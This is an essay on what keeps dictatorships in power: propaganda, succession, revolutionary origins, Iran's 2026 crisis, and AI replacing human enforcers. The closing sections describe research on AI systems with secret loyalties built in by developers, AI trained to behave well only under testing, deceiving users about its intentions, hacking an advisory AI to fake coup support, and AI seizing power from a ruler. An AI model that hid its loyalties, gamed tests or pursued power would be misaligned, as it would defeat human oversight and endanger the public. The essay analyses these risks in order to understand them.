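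In their theory, the public can't directly observe whether a ruler is competent, so it judges from living standards and the news. Better-informed people know the truth, so the ruler buys them off or silences them. An example shows how controlling the news helps an incompetent ruler. Suppose half of all rulers are competent, and that things go well in 80 per cent of years under a competent ruler and 40 per cent under an incompetent one. With honest news, a good report means a 67 per cent chance that the ruler is competent, but an incompetent ruler gets one in only 40 per cent of years. If every ruler can turn half of the bad years into good reports, an incompetent ruler gets a good report in 70 per cent of years, and the public, seeing one, still thinks there is a 56 per cent chance that he is competent.

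Manipulation has diminishing returns, however. If a ruler hides nine bad years out of ten, a good report means only a 51 per cent chance that he is competent, and people may as well ignore the news. He therefore needs some real successes for propaganda to exaggerate. He can also hide only what people can't check for themselves, such as corruption or a distant war, and not the price of bread, which they already know.

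Przeworski makes the more basic criticism that Guriev and Treisman consider only information about performance, not performance itself. He finds it hard to believe that the Chinese Communist Party owes its support to manipulation, and he knows of no evidence that manipulating information has saved a dictator who would otherwise have fallen. He suspects that manipulation only thinly disguises failure when things go badly.

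Peru offers some evidence on the other side. President Alberto Fujimori's intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, recorded the bribes he paid in the 1990s. John McMillan and Pablo Zoido found in *How to Subvert Democracy* (2004) that he typically paid the owner of a television channel about a hundred times as much as a politician. He evidently thought television was the greater danger. In September 2000 a small cable channel he had not bribed broadcast a video of him bribing a congressman, and Fujimori was out of office by the end of November. This doesn't prove that controlled news had kept Fujimori in power, because he had also tamed inflation and defeated most of a violent insurgency. But the bribes suggest that Montesinos, who had every reason to judge correctly, thought controlling the news helped the regime survive.

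The success of electoral dictatorships may depend on what came before them. Aleksandar Matovski traces much of their support to earlier crises that left people longing for order. If so, a dictator who replaces chaos begins with real support, but it may fade as a generation grows up that doesn't remember the chaos. Rulers can also return to fear. Russia under Putin, one of the main examples of rule by spin, closed most of its remaining independent media after invading Ukraine in 2022 and began to imprison people for criticising the war.

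### Separating cause from effect

It is easier to show that a government can create support than to show that this support keeps it in power. China introduced new school textbooks in different provinces in different years between 2004 and 2010. *Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni et al., 2017) uses a survey of nearly 2,000 Peking University students to compare the last students to use the old books with the first to use the new ones. Students who had used the new books expressed more trust in government officials and were more likely to consider China democratic. Some may only have learned which answers were expected. Even if every answer was sincere, the study doesn't show that the students would defend the Communist Party in a crisis, or that their support has made it less likely to fall.

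Long survival can also produce belief, as Kuran's point about children who never hear an objection implies. Gerschewski adds that people accept rules as legitimate only once they have become settled expectations, which takes time. If a government survives for forty years through effective policing, a survey in the fortieth year may find that most people think it entitled to rule. A researcher who compared it with younger regimes could easily conclude that belief had kept it in power. To avoid this mistake, researchers would need to measure belief before anyone knew which regimes would last, and then follow regimes with similar police forces, incomes and foreign allies. Such data exist for a few countries at most.

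The collapse of communism is the closest thing to a test of whether an elite's belief in its right to rule matters apart from its interests. By the 1980s many officials in Eastern Europe no longer believed in communist doctrine, but they still had privileges to lose. If those privileges had been enough to make them fight for the regime, most of these governments should have resisted harder in 1989. China's leaders, many of whom had fought in the revolution, did use force that year. The communist regimes of China, Cuba, Laos, North Korea and Vietnam all survived the Soviet collapse, and in all but North Korea communists had won power mainly through their own armed struggle.

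This pattern fits the idea that conviction and shared struggle hold an elite together when its privileges alone would not. But regimes that came to power with their own armies also depended less on Soviet troops, so they had less to fear when Gorbachev withdrew his protection. In the Soviet Union itself, some officials had found they could turn the state enterprises they managed into private property, which gave them less reason to defend the old system. Belief, Soviet protection and the chance to get rich all changed within a few years, and five surviving regimes are too few to show how much each mattered.

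## Succession and the regimes that have lasted longest

Several of the men who decided to use force in Beijing in 1989 were in their eighties, and most of them were dead within ten years. A regime that lasts for generations has to replace its leaders many times, and its members may fight over each replacement. Democracies choose new leaders by election. A dictator must either name an heir or leave the succession open, and both choices are dangerous.

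Naming an heir is dangerous for a ruler because officials want to please whoever will control their careers. Suppose an official expects to work for another 20 years. If the ruler is likely to live that long, the official's prospects depend entirely on him. If the ruler is 80 and likely to live for three more years, the official can expect to spend 17 of them under someone else. Once the ruler names an heir, the official does better to serve that heir, and an heir with enough such followers has little reason to wait for the ruler to die.

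In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) say this is why most dictators avoid naming a successor, and add that the announcement can turn the rest of the elite against the choice. Many observers think Hosni Mubarak's plan to hand Egypt to his son Gamal alienated the elite before the uprising of 2011. In Zimbabwe, the army removed Robert Mugabe when he seemed to be preparing his wife to succeed him.

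Leaving the succession unsettled only postpones the struggle for power. The Soviet Union had no fixed term for its leaders and no standard way of replacing them. After Stalin died in 1953, his colleagues had the secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, shot within the year. They then forced out Georgy Malenkov in 1955 and Nikita Khrushchev in 1964.

In 2019, after 29 years in power, Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan handed the presidency to Kassym-Jomart Tokayev but stayed on as chairman of the Security Council. When protests over fuel prices spread in January 2022, Tokayev forced Nazarbayev out of that post and had Nazarbayev's ally, the intelligence chief, arrested. Much of the elite hurried to declare its loyalty to Tokayev.

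### Sons, parties and generals

Hereditary rule usually produces an heir who has little reason to seize power early. An eldest son is typically a child when his father takes power, and he expects to inherit by waiting. The elite also knows in advance whom to support. Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell tested this argument in *Delivering Stability* (2014), using data on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. Rivals deposed monarchs less often in states where the eldest son inherited than in states with other succession rules.

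Hereditary succession has weaknesses. Some heirs seize power early, as Qatar's crown prince did in 1995 when he deposed his father, who was abroad. An eldest son also inherits regardless of his ability. Saudi Arabia's royal family handled this by passing the throne among the founder's sons from 1953 to 2015, which gave senior princes some choice over who became king. They exercised that choice in 1964 by deposing King Saud and replacing him with his brother Faisal.

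Mexico's PRI found perhaps the most successful solution to succession of any ruling party. A president served one six-year term and could never return. He chose the party's next candidate, but only near the end of his term, so the heir had little time to build a rival following. Politicians who were passed over could hope to be chosen six years later. Plutarco Elías Calles, who founded the party, kept directing politics after his presidency until Lázaro Cárdenas exiled him to the United States in 1936. After that, every president left on schedule. China similarly limited its presidents to two terms, but Xi Jinping was strong enough to have the limit removed.

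Armies have many possible successors of similar rank. In Brazil, five generals held the presidency in turn between 1964 and 1985, each for a limited term. When one of them had a stroke in 1969, the heads of the armed services kept the civilian vice-president from taking over and consulted senior officers about a replacement. Succession went less smoothly in Argentina, where the junta dismissed President Roberto Viola in 1981 after less than nine months. A military handover can easily turn into a coup because a disappointed general, unlike a disappointed minister, commands troops.

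### When a dictator dies in office

Dictatorships usually survive the dictator's death, even though that is when an unsolved succession problem should be most likely to destroy them. In *When Dictators Die*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016) studied all 79 dictators who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. They summarize the main results in *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, published by Good Authority.

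| | After a natural death in office | After other changes of leader |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's average time in power | 16 years | 7 years |
| Regime intact the following year | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the same year | 6% | 32% |

Uzbekistan's president, Islam Karimov, died in September 2016 after 25 years of harsh personal rule. The constitution called for the chairman of the Senate to take over, but the elite gave the post to the prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, and the regime survived. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz explain that a dying ruler leaves behind people who had chosen to support him and who would risk their privileges by fighting each other. A coup or uprising, by contrast, shows that many people already wanted change.

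Comparing a ruler's death with other changes of leader makes death look safer than it is, because the other changes include revolutions and coups that overthrew the regime itself. An ordinary year is a better comparison. About 5 per cent of all dictatorships fail in an average year, whereas 13 per cent of those whose ruler had died fell by the year after the death. Over five years the difference nearly disappears, since a regime with an annual failure rate of 4.9 per cent has a 78 per cent chance of lasting that long. The danger from a ruler's death therefore seems to be concentrated in the first year. However, regimes with long-serving rulers are probably sturdier than average, so the true effect may be larger.

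Personal rule makes succession more dangerous. According to Good Authority, 22 per cent of highly personalised dictatorships collapsed when the leader died, compared with 6 per cent of those with a strong party or another institution to manage the succession. Guinea had no such institution when Ahmed Sékou Touré died in 1984, and officers seized power eight days later. When his successor, Lansana Conté, died in 2008, another group of officers took over within hours.

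Even so, a survival rate of nearly 80 per cent seems hard to reconcile with Geddes's finding that only four of 51 personalist regimes lasted more than a short time after losing their leader. Part of the explanation is that Geddes's figure includes leaders whom opponents overthrew, which usually ends a personalist regime at once. Dictators who die in office are also an unusual group, because the weakest personalist regimes fall early and never reach a natural succession. In an interview in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023), a researcher describes the early years of personalist rule as the uncertain ones, before the ruler has purged his rivals and protected himself against coups. Finally, a regime may survive the first year after losing its leader and still fall much sooner than a party regime would.

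The difference between 22 and 6 per cent matters more over generations. Suppose a regime loses five leaders to natural death in a century and faces no other danger. It has a 29 per cent chance of surviving all five deaths if the risk of collapse at each is 22 per cent, and a 73 per cent chance if the risk is 6 per cent.

Only about ten of the 79 regimes fell soon after the leader's death, and another dictatorship followed in about seven of those cases. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's 2022 study covers leaders who lost power by any route between 1992 and 2019, excluding monarchies. Democracy followed in 24 per cent of cases when the leader had ruled for at least twenty years, compared with 48 per cent when the leader had ruled for less time. Among long-serving personalist leaders aged 65 or over, the figure was 8 per cent. Repression still tended to ease in the five years after a long-serving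 leader left.

### Who can afford to leave

Although succession is risky, many rulers are afraid to retire while they can still supervise it. Sixty-nine per cent of personalist leaders have gone into exile, been imprisoned or been killed by their opponents, compared with 37 per cent of leaders in party regimes. Geddes and colleagues find that such punishment is more likely when the regime falls with its leader than when it survives him, and more likely when another dictatorship replaces the regime than when democracy follows.

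A party can protect a retired leader because his successors owe their posts to the same organisation and expect to retire themselves. A personal ruler has to rely on one successor's gratitude. In Russia, Vladimir Putin granted Boris Yeltsin immunity on the day Yeltsin resigned, but in Kazakhstan, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev gave Nursultan Nazarbayev less protection.

The two percentages combine leaders who left on schedule with leaders who fled from a mob, so they don't measure the danger of retiring voluntarily. Party leaders leave on schedule more often, which explains some of the gap. But a personal ruler can find few reassuring examples of retirement, so he has good reason to stay. In the 2022 study, leaders who were at least 65 and had already ruled for twenty years stayed in power for a median of 30 years in total. Half of the personalist leaders in this group died in office.

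A ruler who cannot leave office safely is also more dangerous to others. Geddes and colleagues cite several studies which found that dictators who fear punishment after losing power are more likely to start wars. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that repression increased towards the end of long reigns, most of all under leaders who died in office. Karimov's forces, for example, fired on protesters in Andijan in 2005, and he ruled for another eleven years. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz conclude that these leaders survived because their elites agreed on using force. But they inferred this agreement partly from the absence of visible dissent, and officials may also keep quiet out of fear.

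### Regimes born of revolution

The longest-lived dictatorships of the past century replaced their leaders in very different ways.

| Regime | Years in power | Origin | How leaders changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 94 (since 1932) | Conquest by a royal family | Mostly from brother to brother |
| Mexico | 85 (1915–2000) | Revolution and civil war | Fixed terms from the 1930s |
| North Korea | 78 (since 1948) | Soviet occupation | From father to son, twice |
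| China | 77 (since 1949) | Revolution and civil war | Mao's death, then bargaining within the party |
| Soviet Union | 74 (1917–1991) | Revolution and civil war | Death, or removal by colleagues |

No single method of succession explains why the longest-lasting regimes have survived. The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way instead explain durability by how a regime began. In *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability* (2022), the opening chapter of their book *Revolution and Dictatorship*, they argue that violent social revolutions produce unusually durable regimes. In a social revolution, as they define it, a mass movement from outside the state overthrows the old regime by force, the old army and police collapse, and the new rulers try to transform society. This definition excludes military coups and mostly peaceful uprisings such as those of 1989.

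Most revolutionary governments begin weak. The Bolsheviks had almost no presence outside Russia's main cities in October 1917, and Fidel Castro governed Cuba without a party until 1965. Yet revolutionaries tend to seize property, attack religion or try to export their revolution rather than look for allies, as a cautious government would, often because they believe they will win in the end. These actions provoke civil war or invasion, which followed 17 of the 20 revolutions that Levitsky and Way identify.

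Foreign armies destroyed some of the new governments, including the Khmer Rouge regime in Cambodia after four years and the first Taliban regime in Afghanistan after five. According to the theory, the fighting leaves those that survive with three strengths. Leaders who have faced annihilation together see desertion as treason. The revolutionaries build a new army from their own ranks, so its commanders belong to the ruling group. The war also gives them the means and the excuse to destroy landowners, rival parties, independent churches and anyone else who could organise an opposition. These strengths protect the regime from splits in the elite, coups and mass protest.

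The Soviet Union in 1941 is their most dramatic case. Stalin had purged about 90 per cent of the top military commanders and then ignored warnings of a German invasion. When it came, he withdrew to his country house, and by one account he expected the Politburo members who came to see him to arrest him. They asked him to lead instead. (He had also faced no coup during the purges, though his generals had every reason to attempt one.)

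In China, decades of war had fused the Communist Party with its army, while land reform removed the gentry and clan networks that had limited earlier governments. The army stayed loyal when Mao's Cultural Revolution brought the country close to civil war. Cuba expanded its force from 5,000 to 300,000 in response to American hostility, and no party leaders defected during the economic disaster that followed the Soviet collapse.

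Blattman's *How do autocrats hold onto power?* summarises an earlier article by Levitsky and Way on four African ruling parties that faced economic crisis and strong oppositions after 1990. The parties in Mozambique and Zimbabwe had fought their way to power and held together, while those in Kenya and Zambia relied on patronage and broke up. One Zambian politician said he defected because "only a stupid fly" follows a dead body to the grave.

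*Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues, 2020) analysed all dictatorships between 1900 and 2015. Inkstick's *Revolutions and Lasting Change* reports that revolutionary regimes lasted nearly 40 years on average and the others 15. According to Levitsky and Way, 71 per cent of revolutionary regimes survived for at least thirty years, compared with 19 per cent of the rest. Those shares correspond to annual failure rates of about 1.1 and 5.4 per cent. If the lower rate stayed constant, a revolutionary regime would have roughly a one in three chance of lasting a century. Even among party regimes, those with revolutionary origins were less than half as likely to collapse in a given year.

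Critics have focused on which regimes Levitsky and Way include. Berman, in *How good it is to be bad*, asks why they leave out Nazi Germany and Fascist Italy, which transformed their societies and built large security forces but fell in a war they had provoked. Levitsky and Way anticipate this objection, arguing that Hitler and Mussolini came to power through existing institutions, without a collapse of the state. Another problem is that the dates in Levitsky and Way's list give the figure of 71 per cent only if one leaves out two revolutionary governments that lasted just months, in Finland in 1918 and Hungary in 1919.

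Neither omission changes the result much. Adding Finland and Hungary lowers the thirty-year survival rate to about 64 per cent, and adding Germany and Italy as well lowers it to 58 per cent, which is still three times the rate for other dictatorships. The small number of cases is a bigger problem, since a few different outcomes among twenty regimes would change the figure a lot.

The explanation is less secure than the survival figures. Dimitrov, reviewing *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2023), points out that only six of the 20 regimes developed all three sources of strength, and that five of those six were clearly communist. Levitsky and Way exclude 13 regimes because foreign powers controlled them. Nine of those were communist, and six of the nine, including East Germany and Bulgaria, are not usually considered revolutionary. Dimitrov thinks most of these last six had a cohesive elite,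 a loyal security force and no independent rivals anyway. If so, communist rule can produce these strengths without a revolution. Algeria's regime has lasted for six decades with only one of the three.

Levitsky and Way's measures also come close to assuming the conclusion. An elite counts as cohesive if its members rarely defect in a crisis, and an army counts as loyal if it rarely attempts a coup. A regime that suffers neither defections nor coups is bound to survive longer, whatever the reason it avoids them. Levitsky and Way's explanation of how revolutionary origins lead to survival depends on these measures, although the link itself does not.

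Levitsky and Way's theory gives belief a limited role. Ideology makes the founders reckless enough to provoke a war, and after that a shared enemy and a shared army do much to hold the regime together. They expect these effects to fade as threats recede and the founders die, starting with elite unity. Mexico and the Soviet Union followed this course.

### Iran in 2026

The Islamic Republic was 46 years old when protests began in late December 2025. Giustozzi's *Not on the brink*, written before the foreign attack, describes the unrest as the largest since 2009.

 

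Thousands of people died in Iran's crackdown of January 2026, but Giustozzi saw no sign of a split in the security services. He thought a split was most likely to appear in the regular army, which has never been as loyal as the Revolutionary Guards.

The American and Israeli campaign that began by killing Ali Khamenei on 28 February also struck the Guards, the police and the Basij, a militia the Guards control. President Trump urged the Guards to lay down their weapons and told Iranians to take over their government. No uprising followed. *Why the Islamic Republic Still Stands* (Asadzade 2026), written in March, found no credible reports of significant defections from the Guards or the military leadership.

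The 2026 succession was the second in Iran's Islamic Republic. Ruhollah Khomeini had named Hossein Ali Montazeri as his heir but dismissed him in March 1989, after Montazeri criticised the mass execution of prisoners. Khomeini died that June, and Ali Khamenei succeeded him. The choice of Khamenei's son Mojtaba in 2026 was awkward for a republic founded by overthrowing a hereditary monarchy. Mojtaba had never held a government post, though Space War reports that observers believed him to be second-in-command in his father's office. Choosing him at least allowed a leadership under attack to agree on a successor quickly.

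Mojtaba was also injured in the strike and has not appeared in public since. He missed his father's main funeral ceremonies in July and, Hafezi and McDowall report, did not even send a written message. But by 5 December, Azizi (2026) judged in *Tehran Games* that Mojtaba was consolidating his power. In August he had appointed Mohsen Rezaei, who commanded the Guards during the 1980s war with Iraq, to head the Supreme National Security Council. The fighting had paused by December, but Iran was keeping the Strait of Hormuz closed and an American naval blockade was limiting its oil exports.

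Scholars have offered several explanations for the regime's survival, and the order of events helps distinguish between them. Asadzade emphasises institutions, arguing that power in Iran is spread among the Guards, the clergy, the judiciary and many religious organisations, so killing one man did not paralyse the state as it might have in Qaddafi's Libya. This explains the quick succession well, but explains less well why the public stayed at home.

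Fear explains that better. Kadivar notes in *Why the Iranian Regime Owns the Streets* (2026) that the January killings had shattered the opposition's ability to organise, and that bombs and security patrols then made the streets more dangerous. Fear of punishment under a new government may also have kept the enforcers loyal, since they had just killed thousands of protesters.

Wartime nationalism probably added to the calm. Trump suggested that Iran's map might change, and reports spread that Washington was working with armed Kurdish groups. Asadzade quotes a young woman who attended a pro-government rally even though security forces had beaten her at earlier protests. She went because she thought no movement could survive if foreigners occupied or divided the country. Such stories show that some opponents changed their priorities, but not how many. Nationalism also cannot explain why the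 security forces obeyed in January, before the attack.

The role of belief is the hardest to judge. Izadi, in *Why Washington keeps misreading Iran*, cites a recent national survey in which 57 per cent of respondents said they supported the Islamic Republic when asked directly, while a list experiment gave an estimate of 47 per cent. In Izadi's own survey in 2024, only 30 per cent wanted a change of regime, while 57 per cent preferred gradual reform. The government therefore seems to have a large minority of real supporters, although people may support a government under attack without believing in its right to rule.

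It can also bring those supporters onto the streets. Kadivar counts more than 25,000 mosque centres with over two million members, and rallies continued throughout the war. The rallies made it harder for protesters to use the same squares, and may have reassured officials whose colleagues were being killed. Kadivar found that earlier rallies were more common in districts with more mosques, students and state employees, but some of those employees may have attended to protect their jobs.

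Levitsky and Way's theory predicted events in Iran fairly well. They argued in 2022 that Iran's revolutionary forces would obey orders to shoot, as they had in 2009 and 2019, and the forces did so in January 2026. But as with Beijing in 1989, we can't tell from obedience alone whether the commanders acted from belief, fear or an expectation of winning.

Nine months of survival is also limited evidence of durability. If an observer in February thought the regime equally likely to be sturdy, with a 5 per cent chance of falling under such a shock, or brittle, with a 50 per cent chance, its survival should make the observer about 66 per cent confident that it is sturdy. The blockade could still revive the economic grievances behind earlier protests, and a peace settlement would remove the foreign threat that has discouraged dissent. Rezaei is 72, and the regime has not yet faced a crisis without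 the generation that fought Iraq.

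## What changes if AI does the work of enforcers

Iran's government survived January 2026 because enough guards and policemen were willing to shoot. Every regime described so far has depended on people like them, and on clerks, informers and prison staff, any of whom may refuse an order, lie or change sides. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could end this dependence. If robots and software did their jobs, a ruler would no longer have to earn or buy anyone's loyalty. He could eventually replace even the allies who had helped him take power.

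### The case for loyal machines

Davidson and colleagues call an AI system singularly loyal if its developers have trained it to put one person's orders above everyone else's. A president could openly demand such systems for the army, since he is usually its commander-in-chief. The head of an AI company could secretly build in the same loyalty, so that the systems pass every security test and the army buys them in good faith. A few people could also keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to design weapons or break into military computers, which would not require the army to have automated anything.

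The argument assumes that AI is capable enough to replace people, that it reliably obeys, and that no rival has AI as good. Davidson and colleagues consider systems that surpass the best human experts in strategy, hacking and weapons research, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. They wrote in April 2025 that this was far beyond the AI of the time. They forecast that by 2030 companies could afford to run millions or billions of copies of such a system, if it used computing power as efficiently as a human brain does. They also cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate and that mass production could bring this below $1.

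They don't assume that AI systems will obey one person either, because they expect the public to press for systems that follow the law. They worry more about vague instructions. An army might train its robots to obey both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority, and the robots might then carry out an illegal order. A war scare would make such carelessness more likely.

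Exclusive control matters because groups with equally good systems could keep each other in check. In their Forethought report, Davidson and colleagues expect control to become more concentrated as costs rise and companies withhold dangerous abilities from the public. *The coup that arrived early*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that a responsible company would also withhold a dangerous model, and that the report offers no clear way to tell caution from a concentration of power. Its example is Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos, a model that worried American officials so much that they called an emergency meeting with the heads of major banks.

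A ruler could become much safer by automating only part of his enforcers' work. In the earlier example from Boix and Svolik's model, a government needs 60 per cent of all power, and the ruler recruits only enough allies to reach that total. If loyal machines raised his own share to 40 per cent, his allies would hold 20 and outsiders the other 40, so a challenger who had won over every outsider would still need all of the allies. If the ruler's own share reached 60 per cent, he would need no allies.

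In one scenario from the Forethought report, which requires no robots, most officers rely on the same AI system for strategic advice, and plotters hack it to tell each of them that the coup has broad support and is already decided. This would serve the same purpose as the radio broadcast in Singh's account of coups, and it might be more effective because each officer would get the message from a source he consults every day.

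Governments have automated much less than this so far. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, reports that Russia's digital development minister has said AI could replace half of the country's officials. The prime minister of the United Arab Emirates has announced that AI agents will take over half of federal government operations within two years. These are still plans, but automation has gone further in propaganda. Margarita Simonyan, who runs the Russian state broadcaster RT, says that some of its presenters are not real people, and has pointed out that they need no salary and cannot be arrested. They also cannot protest on air, as Marina Ovsyannikova did when she interrupted the news on Russian state television with an anti-war sign after the invasion of Ukraine.

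### Surveillance and unrest in China

The best early evidence concerns facial recognition, which helps police officers but does not replace them. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of nearly three million government contracts. After unrest, local governments bought more facial-recognition AI, and these purchases reduced later unrest. To separate the technology's effect from other differences between places, the study used changes in the weather, which affect how readily people protest. Weather that usually led to protests did so less in places that had already invested heavily in facial recognition. The contracts also helped the suppliers innovate, and MIT News describes a cycle in which the technology quells dissent and demand for it improves the technology.

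The incidents come from a database of news reports, so some of the decline could reflect protests that journalists never heard about. A local decline also need not mean fewer protests nationwide. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, point out that the China Dissent Monitor has recorded more protests even as digital control has deepened. The two findings are compatible, since cameras may prevent some protests in the cities that buy them while unpaid wages and land seizures cause others elsewhere. A rising total does not show that the cameras have failed, because nobody knows how many protests there would have been without them.

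China also had neighbourhood committees, local police stations and informers long before it had AI, so it is hard to say how much the software adds. Carrozza and colleagues think AI may help new autocracies more than established ones, because a government that never built such a network can now buy a ready-made surveillance system. This is plausible, but they also stress how much China's control depends on its human network. If cameras work well only when somebody local can interpret the footage and find the right person, a government that buys them without the network may be disappointed.

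Theory does not settle whether AI helps rulers or activists more. According to a study whose abstract is reproduced on MindBlog (2025), AI strengthens rulers against civil society because governments hold large administrative databases that activists cannot use. The study proves this in a model, but the proof assumes that AI is more useful to whoever has those databases. In *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, Feldstein (2026) argues that AI gives authoritarian leaders scale, speed and efficiency, but also helps activists organise and makes corruption harder to hide.

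### The calibration dilemma

A system that predicts who is dangerous needs a cut-off. If the police set it low, they harass many innocent people and make enemies. If they set it high, they miss some of the people they are looking for. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma and argue that no improvement in the technology will remove it.

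The problem is severe because real threats are rare. Suppose one person in 10,000 is a threat, and a test is 99 per cent accurate both for threats and for everyone else. In a population of a million there are 100 threats, and the test flags 99 of them. It also flags 1 per cent of the 999,900 innocent people, or 9,999, so only about one flagged person in a hundred is a threat. The table repeats the calculation for better tests.

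| Accuracy for threats and for innocent people | Threats flagged | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 99.9% | about 100 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 99.99% | about 100 | about 100 | 50% |
| 99.999% | about 100 | about 10 | 91% |

Anastasopoulos and Lian write that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic". That is true only if the error rate stays the same, and the police don't have to arrest everyone they flag. If they gave the 10,098 people in the first row a second test, equally accurate and independent of the first, about 98 threats and 100 innocent people would still be flagged. In practice the second test would do less well, because two systems will often flag the same innocent people.

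The base-rate argument also depends on how much work it takes to follow up each case. If each case took an investigator a week, 10,098 cases would take about 200 years of one investigator's time. That would be a heavy but perhaps manageable load for a human police force, given that Romania's secret police had an informer for every fifty people and the test flags only one in a hundred. If AI agents could read a suspect's messages and bank records for a few dollars, the load would largely disappear. The base-rate argument is therefore strong against a state that punishes everyone it flags, but much weaker if the state quietly investigates them first.

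Some governments accept AI's errors. According to *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), a Chinese platform called IJOP reportedly links identity cards to physical characteristics and looks for behaviour that might signal instability, and the authorities sometimes intervene even when the results are uncertain. China has used such systems most intensively against the Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The government probably loses little support among the majority when it makes mistakes there, so the political damage from false alarms depends a good deal on who suffers them.

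Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is China's pandemic health code, which covered nearly everyone. A person's green, yellow or red code determined whether they could travel or even leave home. Some people received a red code by mistake and had no workable way to appeal. In 2022, local officials in Henan province reportedly turned depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to protest about their frozen bank accounts. Anger over the restrictions grew into the White Paper protests that November, in which people held up blank sheets of paper. On 7 December the government announced its most sweeping relaxation of the rules, while the police kept detaining some protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this pattern of tightening and sudden loosening "threshold whiplash".

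The episode only partly supports them. The codes were meant to predict infection, and the government also had economic and medical reasons to end the restrictions. In Henan, officials deliberately misused the system to control depositors they had already identified. It was very effective for that purpose and involved no error of prediction.

Anastasopoulos and Lian are more convincing on how people adapt. Once the police rely on certain words, routes or contacts, people start using code words or leave their phones at home, and a model trained on last year's behaviour becomes less accurate. Local officials also distort the data by hiding unrest when their superiors want stability and exaggerating threats when their superiors want vigilance.

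When fear leads people to falsify their preferences, it misleads the ruler and also makes the AI's data still worse. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes the abstract of a study by the political scientist Eddie Yang, who tested this on Chinese censorship. AI censored less accurately where there had already been more censorship and repression, because people had stopped writing what they thought. Its accuracy fell further during crises, when people revealed their real opinions, and more data did not easily solve the problem.

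Iran's government installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the dress code. Women kept breaking it, and the cameras did not prevent the uprising of January 2026. The government put down the uprising with live ammunition, and Anastasopoulos and Lian say the crackdown may have killed more than thirty thousand people.

Anastasopoulos and Lian grant that AI is good at finding a person the police already suspect, and this ability may be more useful to a ruler than they allow. In the threshold model, jailing the one person willing to protest alone can stop a revolt by nine people. Police who know who organised the last march don't need to scan a million strangers to find a suspect. AI can also deter people who only imagine it is watching them, although Anastasopoulos and Lian expect this fear to fade as people see the systems make mistakes.

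### From watching people to controlling them

Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, adds that even if the predictions were perfect, a ruler would still need people to make arrests and clear squares. Those people can shirk, defect or disobey, as Ceauşescu's army eventually did.

However, a ruler can also use the same technology to monitor the enforcers. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Nagawa (2026) argues that civil servants have been able to resist abuses of power because politicians couldn't see exactly what they thought or did. Governments are now collecting more data on their own staff, and AI can merge records once kept in separate systems, so leaders can find and punish disloyal officials on a large scale.

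China has already tried using AI to monitor officials. Gunitsky describes a system called Zero Trust, which compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. In 2019 local governments began to abandon it under pressure from the officials it monitored. The system evidently found misconduct that human inspectors had missed, but the government still needed the officials who were caught. If software had been able to do their jobs, their complaints would have had much less influence.

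If machines did all the enforcement and prediction became far better, several of these objections would be much weaker. Lian's would no longer apply, because in this scenario there are no henchmen to disobey. False alarms would be rarer and easier to check. Repression would still make people angry, but their anger could no longer spread to soldiers with relatives in the crowd. The ruler would also have less need to know what people think. In the model by Gehlbach and colleagues, a ruler who can easily call out his forces is safe whether or not the crowd's cheers are sincere.

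Hidden preferences would remain hard to predict, since people often don't know what they would do in a revolt until one begins. But a government that can defeat any crowd could survive a revolt it didn't expect. The public's remaining power would be economic, because people could still refuse to work. Davidson and colleagues think AI could weaken this power too, by replacing strikers and by giving governments a source of revenue that, like oil, does not depend on taxing citizens. That would require automating most of the economy, a much larger task than automating the police.

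### Whom the machines would obey

Automated enforcement would therefore leave a ruler depending mainly on the second premise, that the machines do what he wants. Even a perfectly obedient machine must be told whom to obey. Davidson (2026), in *Hard cases for AI behavioural design*, describes situations where this is unclear, such as when an order conflicts with the law, when someone has compromised the person giving orders, or when the chain of command is uncertain. The last of these arises whenever a ruler dies. A system loyal to one man needs either a named successor, which revives the old danger of naming an heir, or someone authorized to change its instructions, who would in effect choose the next ruler.

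Machines could also be more likely than soldiers to fail all at once. Suppose a ruler orders 1,000 soldiers to fire on a crowd, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of refusing. About 100 refuse, and the other 900 are probably enough. If the ruler instead uses 1,000 copies of one AI model that has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, and the copies all respond the same way, there is a 90 per cent chance that they all fire and a 10 per cent chance that none do. Real soldiers influence each other, so their refusals are not fully independent, but soldiers still differ more than copies of one model do. A flaw that a hacker finds in one machine may also exist in all the others.

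A ruler also has to find out whose orders the machines really follow. Davidson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that developers could already train AI systems to deceive users about their intentions, but this deception was basic and easy to discover. They think more advanced systems could hide their loyalties far better, although detection methods will improve too.

Passing a test would not prove that a system is loyal, because its developers could have trained it to behave well only during tests. Davidson and colleagues add that someone might use AI systems to seize power without realising that the systems have goals of their own. Such a coup might succeed at first, but the AI systems could then take power from the ruler, much as the Praetorians turned on Roman emperors who had trusted them.

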